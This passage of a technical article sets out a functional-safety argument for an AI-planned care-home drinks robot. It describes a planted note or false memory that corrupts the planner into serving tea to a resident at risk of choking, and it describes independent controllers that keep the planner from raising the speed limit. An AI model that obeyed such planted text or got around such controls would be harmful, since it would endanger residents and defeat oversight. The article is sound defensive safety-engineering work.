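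The AI documents deal more directly with a corrupted planner. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment (as with the drinks robot), and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The report discusses malicious inputs and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, but it offers only guidance. It also says that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it.

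An assessor who uses TR 5469 will want to know the AI's usage level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes its system as level D, which means the AI has no impact on the safety function. The AI predicts how leaked hydrogen spreads and informs the operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. The drinks robot's planner commands movement, so it probably belongs at level C even with a separate stop circuit.

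TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements. According to DIN, the German standards institute, engineers will use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. These are welcome, but they are too general for a tester to use in choosing which notes, sounds or false memories to try on a planner.

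### Why deliberate corruption falls between safety and security

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI, shows how the work usually divides. In it, functional safety covers accidental injury or damage from an AI application's malfunction. Integrity and availability covers falsified data that lets someone manipulate the application or make it unavailable. The false note about Mr Ellis belongs partly to each category, because false data leads to a man choking.

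Two competent reviewers could both miss the note. A security engineer checks that nobody has stolen a password, altered the software or gained access to the network. The note needs none of these, because the planner is supposed to read text in the room. A functional safety engineer checks that the brakes, scanner and controller work, and may assume that nobody is trying to deceive the robot. Each could reasonably approve the design, expecting the other to have dealt with the note.

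Machinery law and the third edition of IEC 61508 both narrow this gap by bringing security into hazard assessment. The design team still has to divide the work sensibly. One way is to record accidental and deliberate causes for each hazard in the STPA table. For "The robot gives tea to someone who can't swallow it safely", the team would list a carer's mistake, an outdated memory and a planted note together, and make one named engineer responsible for all three.

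A security team wants to install a software fix quickly, while a safety team wants to test the changed system first. The drinks robot's separate safety controller makes it easier to meet both needs, because engineers can update the planner without changing the program that enforces the speed limit. They still need to rerun the tests of the planner's behaviour.

### A safety case for the speed limit

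A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a claim specific enough for someone to disprove. For the drinks robot, one such claim is:

No corruption of the planner can make the robot travel faster than 0.2 m/s within one metre of a person.

The first step is to calculate when the robot has to start slowing down. At 1.0 m/s, it takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake to 0.2 m/s at 2 m/s². It travels 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 m in that time, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m. The controller therefore has to respond when the person is at least

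1.00 + 0.44 + 0.96 = 2.40 m

away, plus a margin for measurement error and worn brakes. The rest of the case connects the claim to the design:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Every wheel command passes through the safety controller | Wiring diagrams and an inspection of every port | A maintenance port that reaches the motors directly |
| The controller measures distance without the planner's help | A data-flow review, and tests with false camera images and notes | A scanner map that the planner can edit |
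| The planner can't change the speed limit or the 2.40 m threshold | Attempts by testers who know the design | A settings file that the planner can write to |
| The controller slows the robot in time | Timing and brake tests with a full load and worn brakes | A reaction time above 0.2 seconds |
| A failure of the scanner or controller stops the wheels | Fault injection, and a calculation of the dangerous failure rate | A frozen scanner reading that still renews permission to move |

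The safety case doesn't depend on what corrupted the planner, because a planted note, a false memory or a software bug can affect the wheels only through the commands that reach the controller. Testers can therefore send the controller the full range of speeds, along with malformed, late and missing commands, and check its response at each distance, without having to imagine every possible note. This is why the claim can reasonably include the words "no corruption".

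The evidence should include interruptions while the agent is moving. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that measures such as an agent's interruptibility and its rate of unsafe actions can support functional safety analysis. Interruptibility is more useful here because the controller has to override the planner no matter how often the planner issues unsafe commands.

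An assessor should still object to the claim as written. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.8 m ahead, the robot may be moving at 1.0 m/s with no time to slow down. This can happen without a corrupt planner, but a corrupt one could route the robot close to doorways. The designer can narrow the claim to people the scanner detects at 2.40 m or more, or have the controller slow the robot near every doorway on a fixed map. The second option protects more people but adds a few seconds to each delivery.

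### A claim about the wrong medicine

Suppose the care home also wants the robot to deliver medicine, and the manufacturer claims that it will never give a resident someone else's. That claim is much harder to support, because the laser scanner can't measure whose medicine is in the gripper. The robot has to identify the packet and the resident, and the prescription has to be current. If the planner makes these judgements, the manufacturer's argument depends on the component that may be corrupt.

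Testing can't fill the gap. Even after 3,000 independent test deliveries without an error, the error rate could still be as high as one wrong delivery every 25 days, at 40 deliveries a day. That figure applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones.

It is better to replace the claim with a narrower one that a simple device, similar to the wristband lock for drinks, can enforce. The narrower claim is that the medicine compartment opens only when the packet's barcode and the resident's wristband match the same entry on the nurses' list. The lock has its own reader and controller, so the argument for this claim can follow the one for speed, and testers can try every kind of mismatch.

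The narrower claim doesn't cover several other ways the same harm could happen. A nurse could put the wrong tablets in the packet, a resident could be wearing someone else's wristband, or Mrs Hall could pass her tablets to Mr Ellis. The safety case should list these as assumptions and name who checks each one. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must first try to remove a hazard through design, then add protection, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. So the assessor may well ask why the robot hands over medicine at all, when it could carry the locked compartment to a nurse who knows the residents.
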